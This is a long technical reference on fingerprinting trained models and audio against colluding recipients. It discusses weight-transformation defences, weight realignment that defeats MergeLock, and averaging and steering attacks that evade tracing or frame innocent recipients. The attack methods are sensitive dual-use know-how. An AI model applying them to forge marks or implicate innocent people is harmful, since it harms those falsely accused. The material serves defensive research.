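$$y=W_2\left(\gamma\odot W_1x+\beta\right).$$

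The weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ start out the same for everyone. The fingerprint is in $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which scale and shift each channel (the symbol $\odot$ means each channel has its own multiplier). Two small networks, which the developer keeps, calculate $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from a recipient's 48 bits. The developer can therefore make a copy for a new recipient without further training.

A third network reads the 48 bits from any image the copy generates, so the tracer needs neither the weights nor a list of secret triggers. In tests on ordinary image captions, the network read 99.57% of the bits correctly.

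Ordinary use damages some of the bits. The network reads about 91% of them correctly after cropping, 92% after JPEG compression, and just over 90% after the model is fine-tuned for 10,000 steps. Fei and colleagues therefore accept a match when at least 41 of the 48 bits agree. With this threshold, they recognised every undamaged marked image and accepted none of about a million comparisons that should have failed.

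### Putting the copies out of step

The defence against merging relies on different weights being able to produce the same output. Suppose a channel multiplies its input by 2, then by 3, then by 5, for a total of 30. If the developer changes the 2 to −2 and the 5 to −5, the channel still multiplies by 30. But averaging the two versions gives 0, 3 and 0, so the merged channel multiplies its input by zero.

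Before sending out a copy, the developer flips signs in this way at random, rescales the weights and changes the order of the channels. The scaling factors for each channel have to cancel. If $a_1$ multiplies the channel's weights in $W_1$, $a_2$ those in $W_2$, $a_3$ its entry in $\gamma$ and $a_4$ its entry in $\beta$, then

$$a_1a_2a_3=1\quad\text{and}\quad a_2a_4=1.$$

Reordering means that channel 5 in one copy may compute what channel 90 computes in another. Each copy still computes exactly what it did before, but averaging copies now combines unrelated channels. Each of the three changes badly damaged merged models on its own, and reordering did the most damage.

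*DeepDIST* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) had already used this approach for image classifiers. It applied two transformations that preserved the classifiers' outputs but reduced the accuracy of merged copies to 10% on a ten-class task and 1% on a hundred-class task, no better than guessing. *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (Lei, Gai and colleagues, 2025) also used damage as a deterrent, but its diffusion model produces worse images if a user bypasses the watermark.

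### What averaging does with and without the defence

Fei and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of an image-recognition network's responses to generated images and to real photographs. A lower FID means the generated images are more like the real ones. The unmarked model scored 23.26 and a marked copy scored 24.03.

They then averaged 20 random pairs of copies from their own system and from four earlier ones. The last column shows the share of images that a tracer could attribute to a given colluder, using a threshold at which the tracer would accept a wrong fingerprint one time in 10,000.

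| Averaged copies from | FID | Match with each colluder | Tracer confirms a colluder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 24 to 28 | 71% to 77% | 41% to 53% |
| New system without the transformation | 23.6 | 75% | 47% |
| New system with the transformation | 79.5 | 76% | 47% |

Without the transformation, two colluders get a model as good as the original and have about an even chance of avoiding a match on any one image. The transformation makes them no harder to trace, but it makes their images much worse. Giving the second copy a share of only 10% caused severe damage.

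The match of about 75% is expected from earlier measurements. *The Stable Signature* (2023), which describes one of the four earlier systems, reports that an averaged model keeps the bits on which two copies agree and produces random bits where they differ. *AquaLoRA* (2024), which describes another, reports an average reading of 0.04 where both copies had a 0, 0.97 where both had a 1, and between 0.47 and 0.53 where they differed. Two random 48-bit fingerprints agree on about 24 bits. An averaged copy should therefore match each colluder on those 24 bits and about half of the other 24, for a total of about 36, or 75%.

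As coalitions grew, the match to each member weakened, but the images did not improve. With the transformation, the match was 71% for five colluders, 62% for ten and 59% for twenty. A majority vote on each bit would give similar figures (69%, 62% and 59%), so averaging seems to act much like a vote. Fei and colleagues measured the damage to these images with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares pixels with those of a reference image. The ratio stayed at about 30 decibels for every coalition size in the earlier systems, but in the new system it was below 13 for three colluders and about 11 for twenty.

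They also tried three ways of merging two copies other than plain averaging. The colluders took each weight from a randomly chosen copy, kept whichever weight was larger in absolute value, or averaged the squares of the weights and took the square root. All three did even more damage, with ratios between 5 and 6 decibels, and the match with each colluder stayed near 75%.

Colluders also cannot remove the module without degrading the model's images. Bypassing it destroys the fingerprint but raises the FID to 185, and replacing its weights with random ones raises the FID to 96.

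### How near matches expose innocent recipients

Fei and colleagues do not measure how often a merged copy would implicate an innocent holder. The estimates below are this reference's own. They assume that the developer picks all the fingerprints at random and, for averaged copies, that the bits on which two colluders differ come out at random.

With the 41-bit threshold, an innocent recipient matches a given image from an averaged model by accident about once in 3.2 million cases, so the chance that at least one of 10,000 innocent recipients matches it is about 0.3%. But each colluder passes this threshold only 6% of the time.

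A developer who wants to catch more colluders might lower the threshold to 37 bits, which roughly matches the table's error rate of one in 10,000. Each colluder then passes about 44% of the time, close to the measured 47%. However, with 10,000 recipients, about one innocent person also passes on average. A tracer who names the closest match would accuse an innocent recipient in 23% of images, because that recipient passes and matches better than either colluder.

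The tracer can reduce this risk by collecting many images. If a bit on which the colluders differ varies between images, the tracer can identify and ignore it. Both colluders will match all the remaining bits. If their fingerprints agree on 24 bits, which is typical, the chance that any of 10,000 innocent recipients also matches all 24 is about 0.06%. This method fails if each bit on which the colluders differ has the same value in every image, and the averages in *AquaLoRA* are consistent with either possibility.

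Deliberate framing is more dangerous if the colluders can control the bits. Suppose that two colluders know everyone's fingerprint and can set every bit on which their copies differ. At any position, an innocent recipient has the opposite bit from both of them with probability one quarter. The colluders can match the other three quarters, so the chance that they can reach the threshold for a given innocent recipient is

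$$\sum_{k=41}^{48}\binom{48}{k}\left(\frac34\right)^k\left(\frac14\right)^{48-k}\approx 0.061.$$

The colluders could therefore implicate about 6% of innocent recipients, or roughly 600 out of 10,000. If the tracer required an exact match, each recipient's chance of being implicated would be about one in a million. Allowing seven wrong bits makes that chance about 60,000 times higher.

| Colluders who can set every differing bit | Innocent recipients, out of 10,000, whom they could match exactly | Whom they could match in at least 41 bits |
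|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.01 | about 600 |
| Three | 16 | about 7,500 |
| Five | about 2,200 | nearly all |

The forged copy would also fail to implicate the colluders. If a pair's forged copy just reaches 41 matching bits for a victim, it would typically match each colluder on about 34 bits, well below the threshold.

Averaging does not give colluders this kind of control, because they can't choose how the random bits come out. Picking individual numbers from each copy's $\gamma$ and $\beta$ is unlikely to help either, since the developer's networks can spread each bit of the fingerprint over many numbers. Anyone who obtained those networks could write any fingerprint they liked without colluding.

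Leaking the network that reads fingerprints is also a risk. *The Stable Signature* warns that somebody who obtains this network and an image from another user's copy could put that user's fingerprint on unmarked images. They would not need the codebook, because the network can read the fingerprint from the victim's image.

### Fingerprints that leave room for errors

A developer can choose the fingerprints more carefully, but a code that is frameproof under exact matching is not enough once the tracer allows errors. In the single-1 code with 48 marks, for example, any two fingerprints agree in 46 positions, so each recipient's images match every other recipient's fingerprint closely enough to pass the threshold.

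Fei and colleagues suggest choosing fingerprints that differ from one another in at least 12 positions, and estimate that up to about 20 million could exist. This helps to tell single leakers apart, but does not protect anyone from a pair. To be safe under the 41-bit rule, an innocent recipient C must have the opposite bit from both colluders, A and B, in at least eight positions. If $d$ is the number of positions in which two fingerprints differ, the number of such positions is

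$$\frac{d(A,C)+d(B,C)-d(A,B)}{2}.$$

If C differs from each of the two colluders in 12 positions and the colluders differ from each other in 24, the number of positions where C differs from both is zero, so the colluders together hold every one of C's bits.

If every two fingerprints differ in exactly 24 positions, the formula gives 12, so no pair of colluders can match an innocent recipient's fingerprint in more than 36 of the 48 bits. The rows of a Hadamard matrix provide 48 such fingerprints. So 48 bits can protect 48 recipients from pairs of colluders, with room for errors, but Fei and colleagues' tests had 10,000 recipients.

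### Whether colluders could realign their copies

The transformation changes only how each copy arranges its calculations. Colluders who undid the changes, or gave both copies the same arrangement, could average the copies as if they were undefended.

Fei and colleagues reply that this would take too long. With 128 channels, there are $128!$ possible orders and $2^{256}$ patterns of signs, which make more than $10^{292}$ combinations before counting the scaling factors. The colluders would also have to generate an image to check each guess.

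Colluders can compare the weights, however, instead of guessing blindly. Researchers who merge separately trained networks face the same difficulty, because two networks may compute similar functions with their units in a different order. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) matches units with similar weights before averaging. *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of the field, describes matching the units of a layer as an assignment problem, which a computer can solve efficiently without trying every order.

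Similar defences have already failed in this way. *Disrupting Model Merging* (2025) proposed reordering and rescaling weights to stop strangers from merging published models. *Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that attackers could often restore up to 95% of the merged model's performance by realigning the weights. It proposed a stronger transformation, MergeLock, which mixes weights within the attention layers, and found that realignment then recovered only about 5% of performance.

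Less than a year later, Guo, Zheng and colleagues defeated MergeLock as well in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026). In one set of tests on eight image-classification tasks, merging unprotected models gave an average accuracy of 67.2% on the task of the model under test. Protecting that model with MergeLock cut accuracy to 5.1%, and realigning the protected model before merging restored it to 66.4%. The attack works because fine-tuning changes a model's weights very little compared with their size, so the attacker can use the public model that the protected one was fine-tuned from as a guide to the original arrangement.

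Guo and colleagues did not test the diffusion system, and its added module has no public original to serve as a guide. But the colluders can compare their copies with each other. Before the transformation, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the same for all recipients, so each channel's weights in one copy are a multiple of the corresponding channel's weights in the other. Finding the matching channels takes at most 16,384 pairwise comparisons, and the multiples then give the relative scales and signs.

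The published formula suggests a more basic weakness. The module contains only multiplications and additions, so its effect on $x$ is to multiply it by one matrix and add one vector. The transformation doesn't change the module's output, so it doesn't change this matrix or vector either. Colluders who average the matrices and vectors from two copies therefore get exactly what they would get by averaging the copies without the defence, and they don't need to work out the order of the channels. Fei and colleagues did not test this attack.

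A developer could prevent that shortcut by putting a non-linear step in the middle of the module, but this would rule out some of the sign changes and scalings. The developer could also train different weights for each recipient to make the channels harder to match. Guo and colleagues propose a similar remedy for MergeLock. They push the attention weights away from the public model during fine-tuning, after which their attack recovers an accuracy of only 27.4%. With separate training, the diffusion system could no longer make new copies with little computation.

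The secrecy of the random changes also matters. Fei and colleagues use each recipient's user ID as the seed for reordering the channels, but their security analysis assumes that colluders don't know the seeds. A recipient may well know their own ID, so the developer should derive the seed from both the ID and a secret key.

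## Audio watermarks steered towards a chosen innocent recipient

The coalitions in the experiments described so far only tried to hide. In *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (November 2026), Yangming Liu, Haiyun Li and colleagues also tested coalitions that tried to frame a chosen outsider. Eight colluders succeeded in 92.3% of attempts against one system.

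The marks in this study are in sound recordings, not in model weights. Each recipient gets a differently marked copy of the same recording. The colluders mix the sound of their copies, and a neural network called a decoder reads a codeword from the result.

### What averaging does to five systems

The tests used 300 ten-second speech recordings from 100 speakers, half from a Mandarin collection and half from an English one. For each recording, Liu, Li and colleagues formed coalitions of two, three, five and eight members, and checked that the decoder read every member's copy correctly before mixing the copies. They counted tracing as a failure if the codeword read from the mixture belonged to no member.

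In the simplest attack, the colluders average their copies equally, which requires no knowledge of the marks. The last column of the table leaves out positions where the eight colluders split evenly.

| System | Codeword | Tracing failed, two copies | Tracing failed, eight copies | Bits that followed the majority, eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 16 bits | 99.0% | 100.0% | 84.9% |
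| WavMark | 16 bits | 96.7% | 99.3% | 95.0% |
| TimbreWM | 10 bits | 87.7% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| VoiceMark | 16 bits | 93.7% | 98.7% | 61.9% |
| WMCodec | 16 bits | 99.7% | 99.7% | 62.5% |

The mixtures still scored above 4 on PESQ, a measure of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.6. Averaging also worked when one of five copies was misaligned by up to 50 milliseconds, and when the colluders had compressed their copies as MP3 files.

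Failure rates this high are what one would expect from codewords that no one designed to resist collusion. Suppose two colluders have random 16-bit codewords, and the decoder picks one colluder's bit at random wherever they differ. The result matches one of the two codewords with probability of about

$$2\times\left(\tfrac34\right)^{16}\approx 2\%.$$

For 10 bits, the figure is about 11%. TimbreWM's results for larger coalitions closely match those expected from a majority vote. With random codewords, such a vote would hide three, five and eight colluders in about 83%, 88% and 91% of cases, and the measured rates were 84.7%, 88.0% and 92.0%.

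### Choosing whom the mixture points to

Colluders who know the codebook can exploit a decoder that follows the majority. They can give each copy a different share of the mixture, and the decoder should read a 1 at any position where the copies with a 1 make up more than half of it. The colluders can therefore predict which codeword a mixture will produce and look for shares that produce the victim's.

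Changing one copy's share of the mixture affects every position at once, so these colluders have less freedom than Boneh and Shaw's. In their experiment, Liu, Li and colleagues also gave the colluders no access to the decoder or to an unmarked recording, and did not let a few copies dominate the mixture.

For each coalition, they ranked all the codewords outside it by how strongly the best mixture would favour them, then tried the top ten. This gave 3,000 attempts for each system and coalition size. An attempt succeeded only if the decoder returned the victim's exact codeword.

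| System | Victim's codeword read, five colluders | Victim's codeword read, eight colluders |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 41.9% | 43.6% |
| WavMark | 51.4% | 54.4% |
| TimbreWM | 78.4% | 92.3% |
| VoiceMark | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| WMCodec | 1.0% | 1.3% |

TimbreWM was the easiest to steer partly because its codewords are shorter, so fewer bits have to match the target. If errors in different bits were independent, AudioSeal's 43.6% would mean that about 95% of the bits matched, and at that rate a 10-bit codeword would match in full about 60% of the time. The rest of the difference probably comes from TimbreWM's strict majority rule.

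### When mixing changes bits that the copies share

VoiceMark and WMCodec were hard to steer because their decoders follow the colluders' bits less closely. Even when most of the eight colluders had a 1 at a position, the decoder's chance of reading a 1 stayed fairly close to one half.

Liu, Li and colleagues examined this more closely by mixing pairs of copies whose codewords differed in a single bit. With AudioSeal, 299 of 300 pairs produced only the two original codewords, whatever the proportions. VoiceMark often returned a third codeword when the proportions were nearly equal. Since the two copies agreed on the other 15 bits, mixing must have changed at least one bit they shared. This breaks the marking assumption, which *Towards joint decoding of binary Tardos fingerprinting codes* had already called unrealistic for multimedia because colluders can merge samples.

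The likely cause is the way VoiceMark stores its marks. *VoiceMark* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) converts the 16 bits into four digits with 16 possible values each. The decoder picks a value for each digit and converts the digits back into bits. Suppose one copy has 0110 (the digit 6) and the other has 0111 (the digit 7). The decoder learns these as two separate categories, so it may decode a sound halfway between them as the digit 12, or 1100 in binary, which differs from both copies in bits where they agree.

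AudioSeal avoids this problem because its decoder has a separate output for each bit (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024, *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*). WMCodec also uses four digits with 16 possible values each, a "4-digit base-16 model" (Zhou, Yi and colleagues, 2024, *WMCodec*), but the one-bit test did not include it.

A developer could treat each digit as a single mark with 16 states. If mixing changes only digits on which the copies differ, the wide-sense rule still holds for VoiceMark. That rule lets colluders write any symbol at a detectable position, and a code designed for it would protect innocent recipients. The code would not protect them if mixing also changes digits that all the copies share. The published results do not show which digits mixing changes.

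VoiceMark and WMCodec may still be vulnerable to framing despite the low success rates. A random guess would match a given 16-bit codeword once in 65,536 attempts, so a success rate of 1% is more than 600 times better than chance. The attack was also designed for decoders that treat bits separately, and Liu, Li and colleagues leave open whether an attack designed for digits would do better.

### How many codewords belong to somebody

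The experiment treated every possible codeword as belonging to a recipient. A developer with 1,000 recipients would use about 1.5% of the 65,536 possible 16-bit codewords, but nearly all of the 1,024 possible 10-bit ones.

Colluders who are only trying to hide can still implicate an innocent recipient. Suppose the developer assigns codewords at random and accuses someone only on an exact match. When two recipients average their TimbreWM copies, the decoder returns a codeword from outside the coalition 87.7% of the time, and almost every such codeword belongs to another recipient. The developer would therefore accuse an innocent recipient in about 86% of these leaks, compared with about 1.5% for AudioSeal.

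Colluders who want to frame someone also have fewer real people to choose from when codewords are longer. Among the ten easiest 16-bit targets, the chance that at least one belongs to a recipient is about 14%. Colluders could try targets further down the list, but those would be harder to reach, and the experiment did not measure how much harder. The published rates are also of little use for estimating how often colluders could frame one particular person.

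Mixing itself limits a small coalition's choice of victims. If every bit follows the weighted majority, three colluders can produce only four codewords, their own three and the majority word. Five colluders can produce at most 81, however long the codewords are, because there are 81 ways for five unequal votes to decide an outcome. Five of these codewords are the colluders' own. With 1,000 recipients and 16 bits, the other 76 would include about one innocent recipient's codeword on average, but with 10 bits they could include as many as 74.

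Eight colluders have far more options. Each bit's tipping point is a plane in the seven-dimensional space of possible shares, and 16 planes divide that space into at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{7}\binom{16}{i}=26{,}333$$

regions, each of which gives one codeword. That is 40% of all 16-bit codewords. The true number is lower because shares cannot be negative, but it could still include hundreds of the 1,000 recipients.

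Choosing the codewords more carefully cannot solve this when the code is so short. By the bounds given earlier, a 16-bit code can serve at most 16 recipients if it is frameproof against coalitions of five.

Unused codewords protect innocent recipients only if the tracer accuses nobody after recovering one. San Roman and colleagues instead choose the registered codeword that differs from the recovered one in the fewest bits. With 1,000 random 16-bit codewords, one or two innocent recipients usually have codewords within two bits of any given word. If two colluders average their copies and each bit where their codewords differ is recovered as a random value, this rule would name an innocent recipient about 79% of the time, compared with 1.5% for exact matching.

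The nearest-match rule also causes errors without collusion. San Roman and colleagues tested it on recordings altered by ordinary edits such as compression and filtering. Among the recordings in which AudioSeal detected a mark, the share attributed to the wrong codeword rose from 2.5% with ten registered codewords to 11.8% with 10,000. For WavMark, it rose from 0.2% to 4.0%. *XAttnMark* (2025) reports more accurate attribution, but the collusion study did not include it.

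Requiring an exact match would also make deliberate framing harder, as it does for the 48-bit image fingerprints. If AudioSeal's bit errors were independent, allowing one wrong bit would raise the colluders' success rate from 43.6% to about 80%.

### Rejecting uncertain readings

A decoder usually gives both a value and a confidence for each bit. Liu, Li and colleagues used the confidences to screen out mixtures. Their tracer accepts a codeword only if the average and lowest confidences are both high enough and the confidence does not vary too much between bits. They set these limits to accept at least 95% of unmixed copies from one group of speakers, then tested them on other speakers.

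| System, eight colluders | Unmixed copies accepted | Equal averages rejected | Framing success before screening | Framing success after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 94.7% | 100.0% | 43.6% | 2.4% |
| WavMark | 94.7% | 100.0% | 54.4% | 4.4% |
| TimbreWM | 95.0% | 100.0% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| VoiceMark | 94.3% | 77.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| WMCodec | 95.0% | 88.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

The screen should work because the copy with the largest share of the mixture has a codeword that differs from the victim's in at least one bit, and at that bit it pulls the decoder away from the victim's value. With eight colluders, the largest share is at least one eighth, so no mixture can support the victim's codeword as fully as the victim's own copy does. Rounding each bit to 0 or 1 discards this evidence, but testing each recipient's mark by linear correlation keeps it. *Attributable-Watermarking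 of Speech Generative Models* (2022) shows that, under such a test, mixing copies that test negative for an innocent recipient cannot produce a positive result.

The screen protects innocent recipients but lets colluders go, since rejecting a codeword does not reveal who made the mixture. It also rejects about one in twenty genuine copies. That share could be higher for leaked copies that someone has compressed or re-recorded, but the study does not report results for such copies or for smaller coalitions.

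Most importantly, Liu, Li and colleagues did not test colluders who try to get past the screen. Their colluders chose shares that favoured the victim at every bit, but did not aim for the pattern of confidence that the screen checks for. Colluders with access to the decoder could aim for it directly. In a related attack, such access let San Roman and colleagues hide AudioSeal's marks from its detector with little loss of sound quality. They recommend keeping the detector's weights secret.

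### Marks written with the developer's own tools

Confidence screening is also unlikely to help if an attacker can write a complete new mark, because the result should look like an ordinary marked copy. *Yours or Mine?* (2025) found that attackers with a system's embedder, the network that writes marks, could replace the mark in a recording with their own, and the decoder then read the new mark perfectly. The attackers in that study wanted to claim ownership, but an attacker could use the same embedder to write an innocent recipient's codeword.

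Nurlanov and colleagues tested this kind of framing on images. They gave an attacker VectorMark's embedder and an innocent recipient's key. The attacker averaged five colluders' marked copies of each image and added the innocent recipient's mark. The tracer attributed all 1,000 images to that recipient and none to the colluders. VectorMark's resistance to averaging did not help, because the attacker could add the recipient's mark directly instead of building it from the colluders' marks.

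An attacker may not need the embedder. Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel (*Watermark copy attack*, 2000) estimated the mark in one image by filtering and transferred it to another, without knowing the key or how the watermark worked. Someone who obtained an image marked for an innocent recipient could use this method to copy the mark onto an image the recipient never received.

Nurlanov and colleagues therefore recommend restricting access to the embedder and the keys, and checking any match against independent evidence such as access logs, which could show whether the accused ever received the leaked file.

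## Whether trained weights meet the assumptions of the codes

Boneh and Shaw acknowledged that the marking assumption was unproven for software. It is also unproven for trained models, and some of the experiments on classifiers and audio violated it. Colluders who violate it can escape if the damaged marks leave the tracer with too little evidence, but they can frame somebody only if the recovered marks also move towards one innocent recipient's codeword.

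Letting colluders escape does less harm than accusing an innocent recipient. A tracer that accused an innocent recipient half the time would be useless, but Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues note that researchers often consider one that misses half of all coalitions a sufficient deterrent, since colluders can't tell in advance whether they will be caught.

The table lists seven conditions that the codes or their designers rely on. "Fixed codes" means the frameproof, secure frameproof, IPP and traceability codes, whose guarantees hold even if the codebook is public.

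| Condition | Who needs it to protect an innocent recipient | Evidence from marked models and media | What a failure allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks that the colluders share stay fixed | Fixed codes and the staircase code | Held for marks read from the weights of small networks, but failed for 4% to 32% of a digit classifier's answers after averaging | Escape, and framing under the codes in the second column |
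| Colluders can find differing marks and set each one separately | Nobody | True for marks in single weights, false for marks along secret directions | Neither, since colluders lose control |
| Colluders write only values they hold | IPP, traceability and narrow-sense frameproof codes | True for readable bits, false for averaged numbers and some merged classifiers' labels | Both |
| Destroying the marks ruins the model | Nobody | Usually false | Escape |
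| The decoder reads each mark separately | Fixed codes | True when a matrix reads the weights, false for VoiceMark | Both |
| The coalition has at most $c$ copies | Most fixed codes, and tracers who always accuse the highest scorer | Unknown, and one party may hold several copies | Both, but only escape under Tardos's code |
| The secrets stay secret | Everybody, though the secrets differ | Queries reveal triggers, and a leaked embedder made framing easy | Both |

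### Damage to marks that the colluders share

Someone with a model, unlike the owner of a logarithm table, can easily alter marks without finding them. Fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation (rounding the weights to save space) all change many weights at once. If the developer made a mark by shifting one weight slightly, quantisation can erase it. A mark spread over thousands of weights is safer, because most of the rounding errors cancel out.

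Fingerprinting researchers once hoped that damaging a mark would also ruin the marked object. *Fingerprinting Long Forgiving Messages* (Blakley, Meadows and Purdy, 1985) cites Neal Wagner's definition of a "perfect fingerprint" as one that nobody can make unrecognisable without making the object unusable. Most marks in neural networks are far from meeting this definition. When Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues averaged two classifiers with ordinary marks, the averaged model stayed accurate, but most of the marks stopped working. The module that Fei and colleagues add to an image generator comes closer, since bypassing it ruins the images, but colluders may be able to merge two such modules without ruining them.

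Under a frameproof code, damage to marks leads to framing more easily when the colluders need to change fewer of the marks they share. In the 121-mark polynomial code, five colluders may need to change only one shared mark.

The developer can widen this margin by using more blocks. Polynomials of degree at most two modulo 23, evaluated at 23 points, give a code of 529 marks for up to 12,167 recipients. Five colluders together match a victim in at most ten blocks, so they would have to change at least 13 shared marks, or seven if the tracer accepts a codeword with six wrong marks. Accidental damage is very unlikely to change the right ones. But a wider margin does not protect against colluders who have learned how to write marks, because they can change 13 almost as easily as one.

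Tardos's code responds differently. With the symmetric score, everything the colluders gain on average comes from the marks they share. Where their marks differ, the gains and losses cancel over the possible biases, whatever they write. If damage flips a fraction $v$ of the shared marks at random, each flip turns a gain into an equal loss, and the colluders' combined score averages about

$$\frac{2}{\pi}(1-2v)$$

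per mark. At $v=10\%$ they lose a fifth of their score, and at 50% they lose all of it. An innocent recipient's score still averages zero. To make the colluders stand out as clearly as before, the developer needs about $1/(1-2v)^2$ times as many marks.

A flipped mark can therefore complete a forgery under a frameproof code but would only weaken the evidence under Tardos's code. This is a good reason to prefer Tardos's code when merging models damages their marks, provided the developer can keep the codewords secret.

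### What colluders can see and write

Boneh and Shaw assume that colluders can find and set every mark that differs between their copies. This assumption is cautious, so innocent recipients are safer when it is false. Secret directions, for example, prevent three holders of the Fano code from framing a fourth by mixing their copies.

How the developer makes the copies affects what colluders can learn by comparing them. If the developer edits a few weights and leaves the rest identical, two colluders can see exactly where their copies differ, but can't see the marks they share. If the developer trains each copy separately, nearly every weight may differ, so the colluders can't tell marks from ordinary variation. But there are then no untouched weights to hold the shared marks, and merging the copies changes almost all of the weights. In that case the marking assumption no longer follows from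 how the file is built, and the developer has to test whether the tracer still reads shared marks correctly.

The assumption that colluders write only values they hold is safe for readable bits. When marks have more than two states, however, merging the colluders' models can produce a value that none of them holds. If an innocent recipient holds that value, the colluders have unintentionally moved towards that person's codeword. Writing each symbol as a block of bits avoids this problem for a frameproof code, but only if the bits the colluders share stay fixed.

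If a decoder reads each group of bits as one digit, as VoiceMark's does, one wrong digit can change several shared bits at once. This weakens any safety margin counted in single bits. Counting each digit as one mark gives a more realistic margin.

Tardos's bound allows for errors that come in groups, but not for errors that depend on an innocent recipient's marks. BlackCATT's trigger adjustments may cause errors of the second kind. Tests found few signs of this, but all participants in those tests had similar data. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues expect further difficulties when the participants' data differ.

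### Too many copies, and secrets that leak

A code designed for coalitions of five protects against attacks that combine up to five different codewords, whether one person holds them or several do. A company could obtain several copies through subsidiaries, and in federated learning one participant could pose as two. If each new version of a model carries a new codeword, a customer who keeps five versions also holds five codewords. The developer can avoid this by reusing a customer's codeword in every version, but must still know which customers are the same party.

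In the 121-mark code, a sixth copy can be enough to frame somebody, because six colluders can between them match all eleven of the victim's blocks. They still need the right six codewords, and a customer who buys copies under false names can't choose which codewords arrive. Tardos's code doesn't have this weakness. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) proves the same for a code that also tolerates errors. That code's bound on false accusations holds for coalitions of any size, as long as the colluders never see an innocent recipient's codeword.

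The codes also differ in what the developer must keep secret. Tardos's code needs secret codewords, while a frameproof code's codebook can be public as long as the means of writing marks stays secret. This means hiding the matrix and the directions for marks along secret directions, or the triggers for marks in a model's answers.

These secrets are hard to keep once the developer uses them. To prove an accusation, the developer has to show an expert how to read the marks, and someone who can read them can usually work out how to write them. If the method becomes public at a trial, a later leak that points to another customer is much weaker evidence. Confidential inspection by a court-appointed expert would help, as would keeping a separate set of marks for later cases.

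In federated learning, the server that combines the participants' updates also holds all the secrets. BlackCATT assumes that the server's operator is honest. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues call this assumption restrictive, because the operator could have a reason to join the colluders. The operator could then give them an innocent participant's labels, or mark a copy with those labels itself. No choice of code prevents this. The asymmetric version of Tardos's code addresses the problem for ordinary files, but it requires a way to insert marks without seeing them.

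### Codes that tolerate damaged marks

A developer who expects some shared marks to change can write each mark several times and take a majority vote, but this multiplies the number of marks. Using a code that tolerates these errors is usually more efficient.

Boneh and Shaw's staircase code needs only a small change to do this. In the example with four recipients and 214 marks per block, a single stray 1 in block 1 was enough to accuse A. The tracer could instead accuse A only if more than 30 marks in block 1 are 1s, and D only if more than 30 marks in block 3 are 0s. If merging flips 5% of the shared marks at random, block 1 will contain about 11 stray 1s, and the chance of more than 30 is at most about one in a million.

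The colluders still can't all avoid accusation. If block 1 has 30 ones, block 2 can have at most 65 without the tracer accusing B. Block 3 can then have at most 113 without the tracer accusing C, but it needs at least 184 to protect D. The blocks in Boneh and Shaw's proof are already long enough to allow this change for four recipients, although the code is still far too long for a thousand. The protection also fails abruptly. If merging flips 20% of the shared marks, block 1 will contain about 43 ones and the tracer will accuse A.

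Later codes handle *erasures*, which leave a mark unreadable, separately from *errors*, which give the tracer a wrong value. Erasures do less harm because the tracer knows which marks to ignore. A language model that refuses to answer a secret question produces an erasure, and so does a weight that averages to zero. A classifier produces an error if it gives a label that none of the colluders' copies gave. The tracer can treat a bit as erased if the decoder's confidence in it is low, which may turn some errors into erasures.

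Ordinary codes allow erasures where the colluders' copies differ, and *robust* codes also allow some where the copies agree. *Making Collusion-Secure Codes (More) Robust against Bit Erasure* (Nuida, 2009) gives a general way to convert an ordinary $c$-secure code into one that tolerates a limited number of these extra erasures. Applied to an earlier short code, the conversion gives a length proportional to $c^2\log^2 c$, so doubling the coalition size makes the code somewhat more than four times as long. According to *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, the code in *Robust fingerprinting codes* (Boneh, Kiayias and Montgomery, 2010) has nearly the shortest possible length and can tolerate the erasure of almost all the marks. But every mark that remains readable must obey the marking assumption, so the guarantee does not cover a merged model that gives even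 a few wrong answers.

A code that tolerates errors also tolerates nearly twice as many erasures, because the tracer can fill each erased position with a random bit and will be right about half the time. However, tolerance of erasures does not necessarily imply tolerance of errors.

### Hiding the real marks among decoys

*Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* explains that Tardos's code can't tolerate errors in a constant fraction of its marks for coalitions of every size, because larger coalitions share fewer marks. With Tardos's biases, two colluders share about 75% of their marks, five share 49%, ten share 35% and a hundred share 11%. If a hundred colluders can change 11% of the codeword and know which marks to change, they can release a word of all 0s, which carries no evidence against anyone.

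To remedy this, the developer adds four decoys for every real mark, two that are 0 in every copy and two that are 1 in every copy, then shuffles all the marks into a secret order. Colluders can't distinguish a decoy from a real mark that they share. If they spoil shared marks, most of the spoiled marks will be decoys, which the tracer discards. The underlying code tolerates errors in one in 25 of the real marks that the colluders share. With the decoys, the whole code is five times as long and tolerates errors in one in 75 of all its marks, or 1.3%. For 1,000 recipients and coalitions of five, Tardos's code grows from 30,000 marks to 150,000.

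Even with the fivefold length, innocent recipients face a higher risk of accusation, because the tracer allows for the colluders' lower scores by accusing at half of Tardos's threshold. Tardos's proof covers only the full threshold. In the same example, the threshold falls from 1,200 to 600. If five colluders write a 1 wherever their copies differ, the chance of accusing somebody innocent is then about 3% instead of the intended 1%. Making the already lengthened code about four times as long restores the margin and brings the total to 600,000 marks.

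Steinke and Ullman use the same idea with more decoys and tolerate any error rate $\beta$ below one half. No code can do better, because a coalition that writes random bits is wrong on only half of the marks it shares, and random bits are no evidence against anyone. The share of decoys is $\tfrac34+\tfrac{\beta}{2}$, so at an error rate of 30%, nine marks in ten are decoys. The length is

$$\ell=O\!\left(\frac{c^2\log(1/\delta)}{\left(\tfrac12-\beta\right)^4}\right),$$

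where $\delta$ is the share of innocent recipients whom the tracer may falsely accuse. Steinke and Ullman are mainly interested in statistics and privacy, where wrongly naming a small share of people can be acceptable. A developer would have to set $\delta$ far below one in the number of recipients.

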